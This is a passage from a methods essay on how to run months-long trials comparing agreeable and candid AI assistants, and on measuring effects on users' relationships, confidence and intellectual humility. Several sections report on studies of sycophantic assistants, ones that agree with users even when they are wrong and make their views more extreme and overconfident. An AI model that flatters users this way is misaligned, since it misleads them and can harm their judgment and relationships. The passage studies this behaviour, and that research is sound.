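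For an AI assistant, an extension could add a hidden instruction to the user's message before it is sent or rewrite the reply before the user sees it. Rewriting is more awkward because the product would still store its original reply, so its next answer would follow from words the user never read. The extension would also have to hold back each reply until it was complete, although users expect to see the words appear one by one.

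Phones are a bigger problem here than in the social media trial, where reading the feed on a phone only diluted the treatment. Assistants keep a history that users can open on any device. The woman who quarrels with her sister could read a candid answer on her laptop, then open the same conversation on her phone and find the original answer, which supported her side. She would then know what the experiment was about.

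*GPTFootprint* (2025) required participants to download and unzip an extension, install it by hand and use ChatGPT only in Chrome for seven days. Piccardi and colleagues made installation easier with links that guided people through each step, but restricting people to one browser for half a year would still change how they use an assistant.

Extensions are more useful for observing existing products than for altering their personality. Zhao and colleagues' extension, for example, could detect ChatGPT conversations held on a phone. Data donation is another way to observe use. Cheng and colleagues built a tool that lets people upload their ChatGPT or Claude history. A model classifies the messages, and the researchers receive only the labels and totals. Of the 139 people they invited to donate, 52 finished, so donors may not be typical of a trial's participants.

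### Running the trial inside a company

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint trial by MIT and OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT in one of three randomly assigned forms: text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Participants had the real product but did not use it naturally, because the researchers told them to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. They averaged 5.3 minutes.

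A company could change the assistant's personality for consenting users, who would keep using it as usual on their own devices. Nobody would need to pay them to have conversations, so the trial would show how much agreement or candor people encounter in ordinary use. The company would still have to survey them, because transcripts leave out some of the effects. Anthropic notes that it cannot tell from transcripts of people asking Claude for guidance whether Claude changed their minds, or whom they would have asked instead.

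This is the most realistic way to deliver the assistant, but the hardest for independent researchers to arrange. Without a company's help, a platform is better than an extension for a trial of personalities, because an extension cannot reliably keep the assistant's personality consistent across devices.

### How few conversations concern relationships

The small effect of the hidden arguments is a warning about the *dose*, the amount of treatment that people receive. The persuasive assistant reached its subject in 3.4% of conversations, and relationships and personal reflection took up a similar share, 3.2%, of those that Zhao and colleagues collected. Someone who has ten conversations a week for half a year would therefore have

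10 × 26 × 0.032 ≈ 8

on those subjects, fewer than the 12 that Ibrahim and colleagues assigned in three weeks. A trial eight times as long can thus deliver a smaller dose if it leaves people to talk about whatever they like.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a relevant conversation. The table applies several published shares to the same 260 conversations.

| What counts | Share | Expected in 26 weeks |
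|---|---|---|
| Guidance about relationships (Anthropic) | 0.7% | 2 |
| Relationships or personal reflection, among all ChatGPT messages (earlier research that Zhao and colleagues cite) | 1.9% | 5 |
| Relationships or personal reflection, among trial participants (Zhao and colleagues) | 3.2% | 8 |
| Personal guidance of any kind (Anthropic) | 6% | 16 |
| Any subjective personal question (Cheng and colleagues) | 38% | 99 |

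Some of these are shares of messages rather than conversations, so the last column is approximate. The highest share comes from ThoughtTrace, a public collection of 8,526 messages. In WildChat, a larger collection, Cheng and colleagues found a share of 18%, but only after filtering out messages with no personal element.

Averages also hide large differences between people. A fifth of Zhao and colleagues' participants said they had never used AI for social purposes, so people like them might have no relevant conversations during a trial.

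Even the relevant conversations do not all separate the arms, because a candid assistant agrees with a user who is right. In the earlier example of a manipulation check, the agreeable assistant agreed 5 percentage points more often than the candid one with users who were right, and 70 points more often with users who were wrong. If people are wrong in half of their quarrels, the assistants' rates of agreement differ by

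½ × 5 + ½ × 70 = 37.5 percentage points.

Applied to eight conversations, that is a difference of three. In six months, the woman might hear a different verdict about three times.

Spreading the conversations out may weaken their effect further. During the run-in, Velez and colleagues ran a pilot in which they paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that either praised it or gave a balanced account of it. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 SD at the time, by 0.10 SD three weeks later (about 58% of the initial difference), and by 0.03 SD after about nine weeks.

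A longer trial would not necessarily produce a larger effect. If the effects of conversations about relationships faded at the same rate and added up as in the earlier formula, 12 conversations in three weeks would have about 9.5 times the effect of one, while eight conversations spread over 26 weeks would have only about 2.2 times the effect. The real figures could be quite different, because views of one's own sister may last longer than views of social media, and in the three-week trial the effect on people's preferred source of advice did not grow from week to week.

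### Assigned topics and free use

Researchers can increase the dose by assigning topics. For example, they could ask everyone to have one conversation a week about a recent disagreement or decision involving someone close to them. That would produce 26 such conversations in half a year, compared with the eight expected if participants chose their own topics.

Assigned topics also make the arms easier to compare, because people in both discuss similar things. If people choose their own topics, someone who dislikes her candid assistant's first comment about her marriage may never bring up her marriage again. The candid arm would then have fewer conversations about relationships, and researchers comparing the logs would be comparing different problems as well as different replies.

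But an assignment also changes what people do. Someone who would soon have forgotten a minor argument might go over it again because the study requires a topic. The topics can also affect people, whatever the assistant's personality. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, Fang and colleagues found that people with assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people with free choice, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Participants therefore need the same schedule and list of topics whichever personality they are assigned, and the list should include situations where the user is likely to be right.

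The strongest objection to assigned topics is that they show what happens when people regularly consult an agreeable or candid assistant about relationships, while a developer needs to know what happens when users consult it as often as they normally would. The persuasion trial had both kinds of result, and they differed by a factor of ten. If the researchers had tested only the open conversation, they would have greatly overstated the effect of a hidden instruction in ordinary use. They still needed that test, because with the hidden arguments alone, nobody could have been sure that the survey could detect a change of mind.

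A trial can measure the effect of personality under both assigned topics and free use by randomizing the type of use along with the assistant. This makes four arms, with an agreeable or candid assistant and either assigned topics or free use. If candor improved relationships only with assigned topics, it would work but come up too rarely in ordinary life to matter much. If it improved them only under free use, people might benefit most from candor on problems they raise themselves, or agreement on subjects outside the assigned topics might affect their relationships. Dividing the participants makes each comparison less precise, so researchers should include both types of use only if each pair of arms is large enough to be informative.

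Researchers could also use the run-in to form blocks, by sending each person's messages from that period to both assistants and counting how often the replies take different sides. They should leave out messages from paid tasks. When Velez and colleagues tested their hidden instructions on opening messages from the run-in, the assistant raised basic income in 23% to 30% of conversations, compared with 3.4% in actual use. The paid research on the economy during the run-in may explain part of the gap.

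### Agreement on other subjects

Counting only conversations about relationships may understate the dose. An agreeable assistant can also praise a weak cover letter, endorse a risky investment or accept a mistaken claim about history. After months of this, a user might expect the same approval from her family or become less inclined to think she could be wrong. The hidden instruction in the persuasion trial affected only a few sentences about one policy, whereas an assistant's personality can show whenever a user shares a view, a plan or a piece of work.

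Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell, which suggests that even mostly impersonal use can affect people's social lives, though the fall may have come from asking others for help rather than from hearing less agreement. In the 28-day trial with OpenAI, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found a narrower effect, in which people's preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from humans toward AI only when their conversations turned personal.

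If relationships respond in the same way, an assistant that agrees with users about their cover letters will have little effect on their relationships. Intellectual humility could respond differently, because people can learn that they are wrong about any subject.

Researchers should therefore record how often users share something the assistant could endorse, whatever the subject, and count conversations about relationships separately. Many requests, such as one for a recipe or a translation, give an assistant nothing to agree with, so counting all 260 conversations would overstate the dose.

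## Measuring changes in relationships

A trial needs separate measures of loneliness, the amount of contact people have, their satisfaction with it, and their conduct toward others, because an assistant may affect each differently. After six months with a candid assistant, for example, a participant might see her sister as often as before, enjoy the visits less, feel no lonelier, and apologize more readily. Whether researchers conclude that her relationships have improved would depend on which of these they ask about.

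| Outcome | Measure | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often do you feel left out? |
| Amount of contact | Lubben Social Network Scale | How many relatives do you see or hear from at least once a month? |
| Amount of contact | Daily interaction count | How many people did you talk or write to for more than two minutes today? |
| Satisfaction with contact | Experience sampling | Who are you with now, and how much are you enjoying their company? |
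| Conduct | Evening diary | Did you disagree with someone close to you today? Did either of you apologize? |

The UCLA and Lubben questions are standard wordings. Researchers would have to write or adapt the others.

### Loneliness and contact

The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 questions in its full version and three in its shortest. *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, a Japanese survey that used the scale, describes loneliness as the unpleasant experience of having relationships that fall short in number or quality. Someone with many acquaintances can therefore score high, while someone content to live alone can score low. But the questions aren't about any particular person. A participant who stopped speaking to her sister could get the same score as before if her friends keep her company.

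The three-question version also leaves little room for scores to improve. In *Increased prevalence of loneliness and associated risk factors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of older Canadians, scores could range from 3 to 9, but about four-fifths of people scored 3 or 4. Someone who starts at 3 cannot score lower, so an assistant that made them less lonely would appear to have no effect. A longer version, such as the eight-question one that Kirk and colleagues used, should distinguish better between people who are rarely lonely.

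The Lubben Social Network Scale has three questions about relatives and the same three about friends: how many the person is in touch with at least monthly, can talk to about private matters, and could call for help. Totals range from 0 to 30, and *The Association Between Individualised Religiosity and Health Behaviour in Denmark* treats a total below 12 as a weak network. The scale measures both the number of ties and the support they offer, but it can miss changes in a single relationship. Its answer options are none, one, two, three or four, five to eight, and nine or more. If a woman can confide in four relatives and then stops confiding in her sister, her answer is still "three or four". Seeing her sister monthly instead of weekly would not change her total either.

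Counts of recent interactions are more sensitive. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on wellbeing and cognitive functioning* supplemented the Lubben scale with questions about how many contacts people had in the past week in person, by phone and online, excluding those they lived with. Such questions need to define an interaction, because otherwise some participants will count an exchange with a cashier and others won't. *Mapping Interpersonal Emotion Regulation in Everyday Life* defined an interaction as a spoken or written exchange of more than two minutes.

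Even a well-defined count of interactions gives a heated argument the same weight as a pleasant lunch. People are also poor at estimating how often they do routine things. In *Reporting on one's behavior*, a Danish survey experiment on hygiene during the pandemic, reference points in the survey influenced the frequencies people reported. Asking about today is safer than asking about a typical week.

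Experience sampling avoids most problems of memory. *Benefits of Social Contact in Individuals With Psychotic Symptoms* describes a study in which participants were asked "With whom am I now?" ten times a day for a week, at random moments within 90-minute windows. If 14 of a person's 70 answers are "family", she spent about a fifth of her waking hours with family. A second question can record how much she was enjoying the company.

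But experience sampling tends to miss rare events, as *Restoration in Its Natural Context* points out, and quarrels are rare. A 20-minute quarrel has about a 22% chance of coinciding with one of these prompts. If the woman has nine quarrels in 26 weeks, and the prompts run for one week a month, they will catch an average of

9 × (6/26) × 0.22 ≈ 0.5

quarrels in the whole trial. An evening diary does better because it covers the whole day. In the study that defined interactions by the two-minute rule, participants completed 86% of their evening diaries over a week. At that rate, a diary kept in the same six weeks would record about 1.8 of the nine quarrels. A monthly question about quarrels with the sister could cover all nine, but only if she remembers them.

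### Why satisfaction and time can come apart

In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the agreeable assistant were less satisfied with their social interactions but spent as much time with others. Time with others depends heavily on routine, such as a shared home, a job or a weekly family lunch, while satisfaction depends on how that time compares with what a person expects from company. Months of effortless agreement from an assistant could raise those expectations even if the time with others stays the same.

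Satisfaction can also rise because a relationship has ended. Suppose the woman spends two hours a week with her sister, which she rates 4 out of 7, and six hours with friends, which she rates 6. Her average is

(2 × 4 + 6 × 6) / 8 = 5.5.

If a participant rates time with her friends at 6 and visits with her sister lower, her average rating rises to 6 when she stops seeing her sister. An agreeable assistant that encouraged her to avoid difficult people could therefore appear to improve her social life. A candid assistant could appear to worsen it for a while if it led her to raise an old grievance that made the next few visits unpleasant and later ones better.

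Researchers can guard against this by asking about specific people. Before randomization, each participant would name a few people who matter to them, including at least one with whom they have recently disagreed. Every later survey would ask about the same people, including those the participant no longer sees. One suitable question is the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, in which people choose which of seven pairs of overlapping circles best shows how close they are to someone. Ibrahim and colleagues used it to measure how close participants felt to their confidants, and Kirk and colleagues used it to measure how close participants felt to the assistant itself.

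### From advice to conduct

An assistant's advice can change how people treat each other only if they follow it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships or about a hobby. About 95% returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby.

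The 75.6% figure is less remarkable when compared with the hobby group, because most people say they followed advice even after a casual chat. The two figures also cover different kinds of acts, and trying a new recipe takes less effort than apologizing to a sister. Luettgau and colleagues caution that participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answer they thought made them look best. Following the advice did not obviously help, since at the follow-up the people who had discussed a problem were no better off psychologically than those who had discussed a hobby.

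A trial of agreeable and candid assistants should use a delayed follow-up, but it should ask what participants did, such as whether a participant has apologized to her sister since the last survey, rather than whether they followed the assistant's advice. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the agreeable assistant in their studies gave advice that was less considerate of others and more focused on the user. If three-quarters of each arm follow their assistant's advice, a question about following advice will show no difference between the arms, even if one group is apologizing and the other is cutting people off.

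More apologies are not always an improvement, because a candid assistant would tell a woman not to apologize for something her sister did. Researchers could have independent raters, who don't know which arm the participant is in, read both sisters' accounts of a quarrel and judge who owed an apology. The outcome would be how often participants apologize when they owe an apology, minus how often they apologize when they don't owe one. Researchers should also report the total number of quarrels in each arm. A candid assistant might prevent the quarrels that a quick apology would have settled, and its users would look less apologetic than they are because only the quarrels that are harder to settle would remain.

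### Asking the other person

Random assignment does not remove errors in what people say about themselves if the assistant affects the errors too. The difference that researchers observe is

reported difference = difference in conduct + difference in reporting error.

Suppose people in the candid arm apologize after 50% of the quarrels that were their fault, and people in the agreeable arm after 40%. If people in the candid arm report this accurately, but those in the agreeable arm are used to approval and overstate their rate by 10 percentage points, both groups will report 50% and the self-reports will show no effect. Self-reports could also overstate the effect, if a candid assistant teaches people that apologizing is admirable and they exaggerate how often they do it.

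The simplest approach is to survey an informant who knows the participant but not which assistant she was assigned. Her sister, for example, could report how often in the past month the participant listened during a disagreement or admitted being wrong. Participants should nominate their informants before randomization, since someone whose assistant has praised her for months might choose a more flattering one. At the end, the researchers can ask the informants to guess which assistant each participant had. If the trial has two arms and far more than half of the guesses are right, the informants were not blind to the assignment.

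A witness, such as a participant's sister, sees only what happens in front of her and may stop answering surveys after a bad quarrel. If that happens more often in one arm, the remaining responses will make that arm's relationships look better than they are.

Diaries kept by both members of a couple provide more detail. Each partner writes about the day without seeing the other's entry. A husband may write that he apologized, while his wife writes that he explained why he had been annoyed. Over several weeks, researchers can see whether both partners report fewer quarrels or only the one with the assistant does. However, diaries require twice as many cooperative people and work best for couples who live together.

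Phone and message records don't rely on participants' memories. With the participant's consent, researchers can collect the times and lengths of calls to a named person, who started them, and how quickly each side replied to messages. They can leave out the content, which also belongs to the other person, who may not have agreed to take part. Records do not always match what people report, as Zhao and colleagues found when they compared reports of AI use with ChatGPT's records. However, call and message records omit time spent in the same room, and a burst of messages may be either a reconciliation or a fight.

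### Tasks with a real cost

People can easily say on a survey that they value a relationship. Researchers can make the answer more credible by requiring people to give something up to back it. *Lab-in-the-field experiments* recommends choices with money at stake for topics such as fairness and dishonesty, where people tend to give socially acceptable answers.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether participants would give up time, rather than money, for their assistant. At the end of the four-week trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their assistant or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who stayed earned nothing for the extra time. At the trial's rate of £12 an hour, the time spent on a five-minute farewell was worth about £1.

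After a month, 44% of participants said goodbye to the assistant. They had reported more sadness about the conversations ending than those who left without saying goodbye (65.6 against 35.9 on a 100-point scale), so the choice has some connection with attachment. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate trial with a single conversation. Halving the odds of 44 to 56 gives a rate of about 28% for that trial. Since that many people would say goodbye to an assistant they had just met, perhaps from politeness or curiosity, 44% is not the share who had become attached. Part of the increase could also reflect differences between the people in the two trials.

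The rate of saying goodbye also did not differ on average between friendly and cold assistants. It was highest for moderately friendly ones but rose again for the coldest. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterward, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions, so people evidently say goodbye for different reasons. The task also measures attachment to an assistant, which might grow without changing how people treat their families.

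A similar task could measure conduct toward a relative by giving participants the chance to give up money or time for them. At the final session, participants could receive a small bonus and the option to spend part of it on flowers or a meal for the relative they had named at the start. Or they could stay on, unpaid, to write that relative a message, which they would then send themselves. This would still be a single gesture prompted by researchers, and participants who had already reconciled with the relative would have less reason to make it. Kirk and colleagues also asked participants each week about donating part of a £5 bonus to charity, but generosity toward strangers may be a poor measure of how people treat their families.

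### Comparing the assistant with a person

If neither assistant changes loneliness, assistants may not affect it, or the scale may be unable to detect a change within the trial. An arm in which people talk to another person can help distinguish these explanations. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports such a trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

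UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the university's account of the study, reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. The drop in the human arm shows that the scale could detect a change within two weeks, which makes the lack of one in the chatbot arm more informative. Students did feel less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling, so a trial that measured only mood after each conversation would have missed the chatbot's failure to reduce loneliness.

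The researchers also looked at what students did once the study no longer required them to text. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of those with a human partner exchanged contact details, while very few kept talking to Sam. This kind of outcome is useful because nobody was paying for the behavior.

The comparison does not show that the difference arose because the partners were human. The paired students had met briefly in person before they began texting, and a fellow student can suggest meeting for lunch. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students offered less in return, and Li's team suspects people need to give support as well as receive it. Most students were also not very lonely to begin with. A trial of assistant personalities could include a small arm in which participants talk to a person, with the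 same schedule and list of topics as the other arms. This would show how much talking to a person for the same amount of time changes each outcome, but it would not help estimate the effect of candor.

### When the questions change the answers

A participant who has to report every evening whether she apologized may start apologizing more. Researchers call this *measurement reactivity*, which means that measuring a behavior changes the behavior or how people report it. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* (Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke, 2024) reviews earlier studies, most of which detected no reactivity, though a few found increases in behaviors such as drinking. In one study of families, parents reported more conflict and warmth as the survey period went on, but their children did not. The parents may have noticed more conflict and warmth without behaving differently,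 which is another reason to ask both sides.

Ottenstein and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 313 students answered surveys either three or nine times a day for a week. Students in both groups grew surer of what they were feeling, by similar amounts, and their mood showed no trend. Tripling the number of surveys made no detectable difference. But every student received at least three a day, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without surveys.

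If the diary questions affect both arms equally, the comparison between assistants remains fair. But if the questions prompt the same behavior as one of the assistants, they can hide some of that assistant's effect. Suppose that without diaries, people apologize 1.0 times a month with an agreeable assistant and 1.5 times with a candid one, and that with nightly diaries, they apologize 1.6 and 1.7 times. The difference between assistants would shrink from 0.5 apologies a month to 0.1 because the diary had already reminded everyone to apologize.

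Researchers can detect whether keeping diaries influences participants by randomizing the survey schedule separately from the assistant. Within each arm, half of the participants would keep diaries for one week a month, and the other half would answer only the first and last surveys. Comparing outcomes between the halves shows whether diaries change them, and comparing the effect of candor between the halves shows whether diaries change that effect. The second comparison is less precise, as in the two-by-two design for warmth and candor, so it would reveal only a fairly large distortion.

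The participants with diaries and those without must answer the same final questions about the same period. Otherwise, a difference between the groups might come from forgetting. In *Assessing recall bias and measurement error in high-frequency social data collection*, for example, people answered questions weekly, monthly or seasonally, and those asked less often usually had to remember a longer period. Someone who adds up six weeks of diaries will probably report more quarrels than someone who thinks back over half a year, even if both had the same number. Reports from sisters and partners are especially useful because researchers can collect them on the same schedule for everyone, whether or not the participant keeps a diary.

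Researchers can also reduce the burden by asking fewer questions at a time. *Smartphone App–Based Survey Deployment Patterns and Longitudinal Response Rate* describes a 32-week trial that randomly assigned people to small, frequent batches of surveys or to larger, less frequent ones. The two groups began with nearly equal response rates, but in the last eight weeks people with small batches returned 58% of their surveys, compared with 50% for the others. A few short questions each week may keep more people answering than a long monthly survey, but they also remind participants more often of what the researchers are studying.

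## Measuring changes in beliefs and intellectual humility

Researchers have to learn about beliefs mainly from the people who hold them, so the exact questions matter. A participant's sister can report whether the participant apologized, but not how sure the participant is of having been right. Suppose a survey asks a participant to rate the statement "My sister caused most of our quarrels this year" from −50 (completely disagree) to 50 (completely agree). The answer's *direction* is the side of zero it falls on, and its *extremity* is its distance from zero. Researchers can also ask how sure the participant is (her *confidence*) and compare her answer with other evidence (its *accuracy*).

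An assistant can change one of these without the others. After six months of the assistant's approval, the woman might still answer 20 but be 90% sure of it instead of 60%. A survey that recorded only her agreement with the statement would miss the change. The change wouldn't necessarily be bad, because she might be right about her sister.

### Why averages can hide the effect

An agreeable assistant pushes people in whatever direction they already lean, so its effects can cancel out. Suppose that 500 participants start at 20 on some statement and 500 at −20, and that six months of agreement move them to 26 and −26. The average is zero both times, although everyone has become more extreme. Researchers can avoid this by signing each person's change according to the starting view:

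signed change = *s* × (final answer − first answer),

where *s* is 1 for people who started above zero and −1 for people who started below it. Everyone in the example then has a signed change of 6.

Researchers have to measure users' starting views in a survey before randomization, since the assistant may already have influenced later answers. People who happen to give an unusually strong answer in that first survey tend to give a more moderate one later, so signed changes may be negative in both arms even if the assistants have no effect. If the average change is −1 in the agreeable arm and −4 in the candid arm, the 3-point difference estimates how the two assistants' effects differ, but neither average alone isolates an assistant's effect.

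Participants who start at exactly zero favor neither side, so their starting attitude can't determine which direction counts as positive. Velez and colleagues scored attitudes as positive toward the side their assistant argued, and chose that side at random for neutral participants. This doesn't work for an agreeable assistant, which has no side until the user takes one. Conlon and Schwardmann instead asked people which way they were leaning and offered only two answers. The answers were informative even though participants weren't paid for accuracy. Among people who had no chat, those leaning toward a higher choice later made detectably higher choices in 29 of the 30 tasks.

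A change in agreement is easy to misread if it ignores participants' starting positions. In Naveed and Fain's study, the change in participants' agreement with the policy statements was 0.36 points less favorable after talking to the objective persona than after talking to the unmodified assistant. This difference could come from people being talked out of their views, but also from people who already opposed a four-day workweek coming to oppose it more strongly. The share of discussions after which participants stood further from neutral is more useful. It was 19.0% with the objective persona and 28.3% with the unmodified assistant. Naveed and Fain report these shares only descriptively, so they are a reason to measure extremity in a longer trial but don't prove an effect.

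### Extremity and certainty after one conversation

The main evidence that an assistant's agreement makes people more extreme comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. In the first, as described by PsyPost, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. In three of the groups, the assistant affirmed their view, challenged it, or had no special instructions. A fourth group talked to it about owning dogs and cats.

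Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the agreeable assistant raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one lowered extremity by 2.28 points relative to the control group. The agreeable and challenging arms were therefore about 5 points apart in extremity, and only about half of that gap came from agreement. The assistant without special instructions did not detectably increase extremity.

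The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third tested what makes agreement influential by having some assistants supply facts and others only validate or disagree. When the assistants supplied facts, people became more extreme after talking to the agreeable one than after talking to the challenging one. The experiment detected no such difference when the assistants left out facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

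If this holds for personal matters, a manipulation check should count the points each assistant raises for and against the user, not just its compliments. It also suggests that an assistant's agreement could have less influence on a user's view of a family quarrel, where the assistant has few facts to add. But the assistant can still emphasize some parts of the user's story over others, for example by dwelling on a promise the user's sister broke and ignoring one the user broke.

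Certainty about gun control cannot show that anyone is overconfident, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. Rathje and colleagues also collected self-ratings, which come closer to measuring overconfidence. People who had talked to agreeable assistants rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Random assignment makes the arms about equally intelligent, and a short chat is unlikely to change that, so a difference in self-ratings means that at least one arm is mistaken. Ibrahim and colleagues detected no such difference between their agreeable and neutral arms after three weeks. Over six months, this reasoning is weaker for empathy, because an assistant might change how empathetic people are.

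### Comparing confidence with results

Forecasts give researchers answers they can check. Suppose a participant makes ten predictions, such as whether her sister will call before Sunday, and says each time that she is 90% sure. Six turn out to be correct. Her overconfidence gap is her average confidence minus the share she got right:

0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points.

The *Brier score* measures the quality of the forecasts as a whole. For each forecast, researchers take the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and square it. The score is the average of these squares:

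[6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 4 × (0.9 − 0)²] / 10 = (0.06 + 3.24) / 10 = 0.33.

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, which is better than the participant did. If she had said 60% each time, matching her success rate, she would have scored 0.24. The extra 0.09 in her actual score is the square of her overconfidence gap, and the other 0.24 reflects what she didn't know.

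A trial needs both the Brier score and the gap between people's average confidence and their accuracy. Someone who is badly overconfident about half her predictions and equally underconfident about the rest can have a gap of zero but a poor Brier score. The Brier score can improve because an assistant taught people something, even if they are as overconfident as before.

The score can also set participants' bonuses, with a larger bonus for a lower score. If the woman privately thinks that a prediction has a 60% chance of being right and reports a probability *p*, her expected penalty is

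0.6 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.4 × *p*²,

which is smallest when *p* is 0.6. Exaggerating her confidence would cost her money on average.

A rise in confidence is hard to interpret on its own. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, chatting with the ordinary assistant made people more confident that they had chosen well, but it also improved accuracy by 0.12 SD on tasks with a correct answer, so at least some of the added confidence was deserved. In contrast, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes how feedback that fits a person's existing guess can increase certainty without bringing the person closer to the truth.

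For a trial about relationships, a good forecasting question is how someone else will answer a survey. Researchers who already survey participants' sisters and partners can ask a participant how likely her sister is to say that the participant listened during their last disagreement, then score the forecast against the sister's answer. Scores on many questions about public events would partly measure the assistant's knowledge instead of the user's, because the assistant could answer them, but it cannot look up what the sister will say.

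Ten forecasts reveal little about one person. Someone who is right 60% of the time will often get anywhere from three to nine out of ten. But a trial compares averages. With 500 people in each arm and independent answers, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√(2 × 0.24 / 5,000) ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 percentage point. The real figure would be somewhat larger, because some people are better forecasters than others.

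### What humility questionnaires measure

Forecasts test confidence in particular predictions. Intellectual humility is broader, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. The General Intellectual Humility Scale has six statements about recognizing that one may be wrong. The Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale, by Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse (2016), has 22 statements in four subscales.

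| Scale or subscale | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General scale | 6 | "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong." |
| Comprehensive: independence of intellect and ego | 5 | "When someone contradicts my most important beliefs, it feels like a personal attack." (reversed) |
| Comprehensive: openness to revising one's viewpoint | 5 | "I am willing to change my opinions on the basis of compelling reason." |
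| Comprehensive: respect for others' viewpoints | 6 | "I am willing to hear others out, even if I disagree with them." |
| Comprehensive: lack of intellectual overconfidence | 6 | "My ideas are usually better than other people's ideas." (reversed) |

Agreement with a reversed statement lowers the score.

The General Intellectual Humility Scale is quick to repeat, but the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale has four subscales that can reveal changes that offset each other. Months of frank correction from an assistant might make a user more willing to revise her opinions but also quicker to feel attacked. If her openness to revising her views rose by 0.3 points per statement and her independence of intellect and ego fell by 0.3, the changes would cancel out in her total score. Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse consider the subscales reliable enough to use separately, so researchers can report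 all four.

Both scales depend on self-knowledge, and Westbrook (2021), in *The Validity of the General Intellectual Humility Scale*, notes the concern that people low in intellectual humility may not know that they are. Someone who never doubts herself may sincerely agree that she reconsiders her opinions when she sees new evidence, while a humbler person may give herself a lower score because she remembers the times she failed to do so.

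The assistants may affect the error in these self-ratings, as they may with reports of apologies. A candid assistant that points out a user's mistakes could make her more willing to reconsider her views and also show her how rarely she used to do so. If her humility rose by 0.2 SD but a stricter standard for judging herself lowered her self-rating by 0.2 SD, the questionnaire would show no change.

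Questions about a particular event are less affected by changes in participants' standards for humility. Researchers can ask a participant whether she looked for reasons she might be wrong in her last disagreement with her sister. At the end of the trial, they can also ask participants to rate how humble they were at the start. If people in the candid arm now rate their earlier selves much lower than they did at the time, their standards have probably changed, although they may also be overestimating how much they have improved.

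### Watching people revise, listen and concede

Tasks can show what people do when they might be wrong. In one, the woman estimates the percentage of adults who speak to a sibling every week and answers 20%. Researchers then show her a survey result of 40%, and she revises her estimate to 30%. The weight she gives to the evidence is

(30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5.

A higher weight does not always mean greater humility, since a gullible person would also give evidence a high weight. Researchers should therefore present strong evidence on some questions, such as a large survey, and weak evidence on others, such as a few online comments. The outcome is the difference between the two weights, which measures how much a person responds to the quality of the evidence. It is 0.5 for someone who gives 0.6 to strong evidence and 0.1 to weak evidence, and 0 for someone who gives 0.8 to both.

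Another task tests whether people will pay to read arguments against their own views. Researchers could give each participant a $1 bonus and let her spend 10 cents of it on the best argument against a view she has expressed. She might buy it out of curiosity, so researchers should also offer her an argument for her view on a different question at the same price. The measure is how much more often people buy opposing arguments than supporting ones.

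Participants can also write about a recent quarrel, and raters who do not know each participant's experimental arm can record whether the participant concedes any fault. As with apologies, conceding more is not always better, so researchers need to distinguish humility from giving in.

Hanel, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, developed a way to make a similar distinction in conversation. They recorded 303 people in 116 15-minute group discussions about university tuition fees, each including an actor who resisted consensus. Linguists gave participants points for engaging with others' arguments, whether they agreed or disagreed, and deducted points for overstated certainty ("obviously") and for *servility*, which means agreeing without engaging ("yeah"). A second pair of raters scored a subset of the participants and reached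 very similar results.

The measure also responded to an experimental treatment. Before the debate, some participants wrote about their most important personal value and others about drinks they liked or disliked. Those who wrote about their values scored 0.27 SD higher on humility. A trial of assistants could score recorded discussions between partners in a similar way, though the scoring takes a lot of expert time.

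Finally, researchers can ask people who know the participant. Meagher, Latendresse and Rowatt (2015), in *Contrasting self-report and consensus ratings of intellectual humility and arrogance*, compared people's ratings of themselves with the shared judgment of others. Several raters are much better than one. If the ratings of any two people who know the woman correlate at 0.3, an average of three ratings has a reliability of

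3 × 0.3 / (1 + 2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.56,

where 1 would mean that the average contained no random error.

### How well questionnaires match behavior

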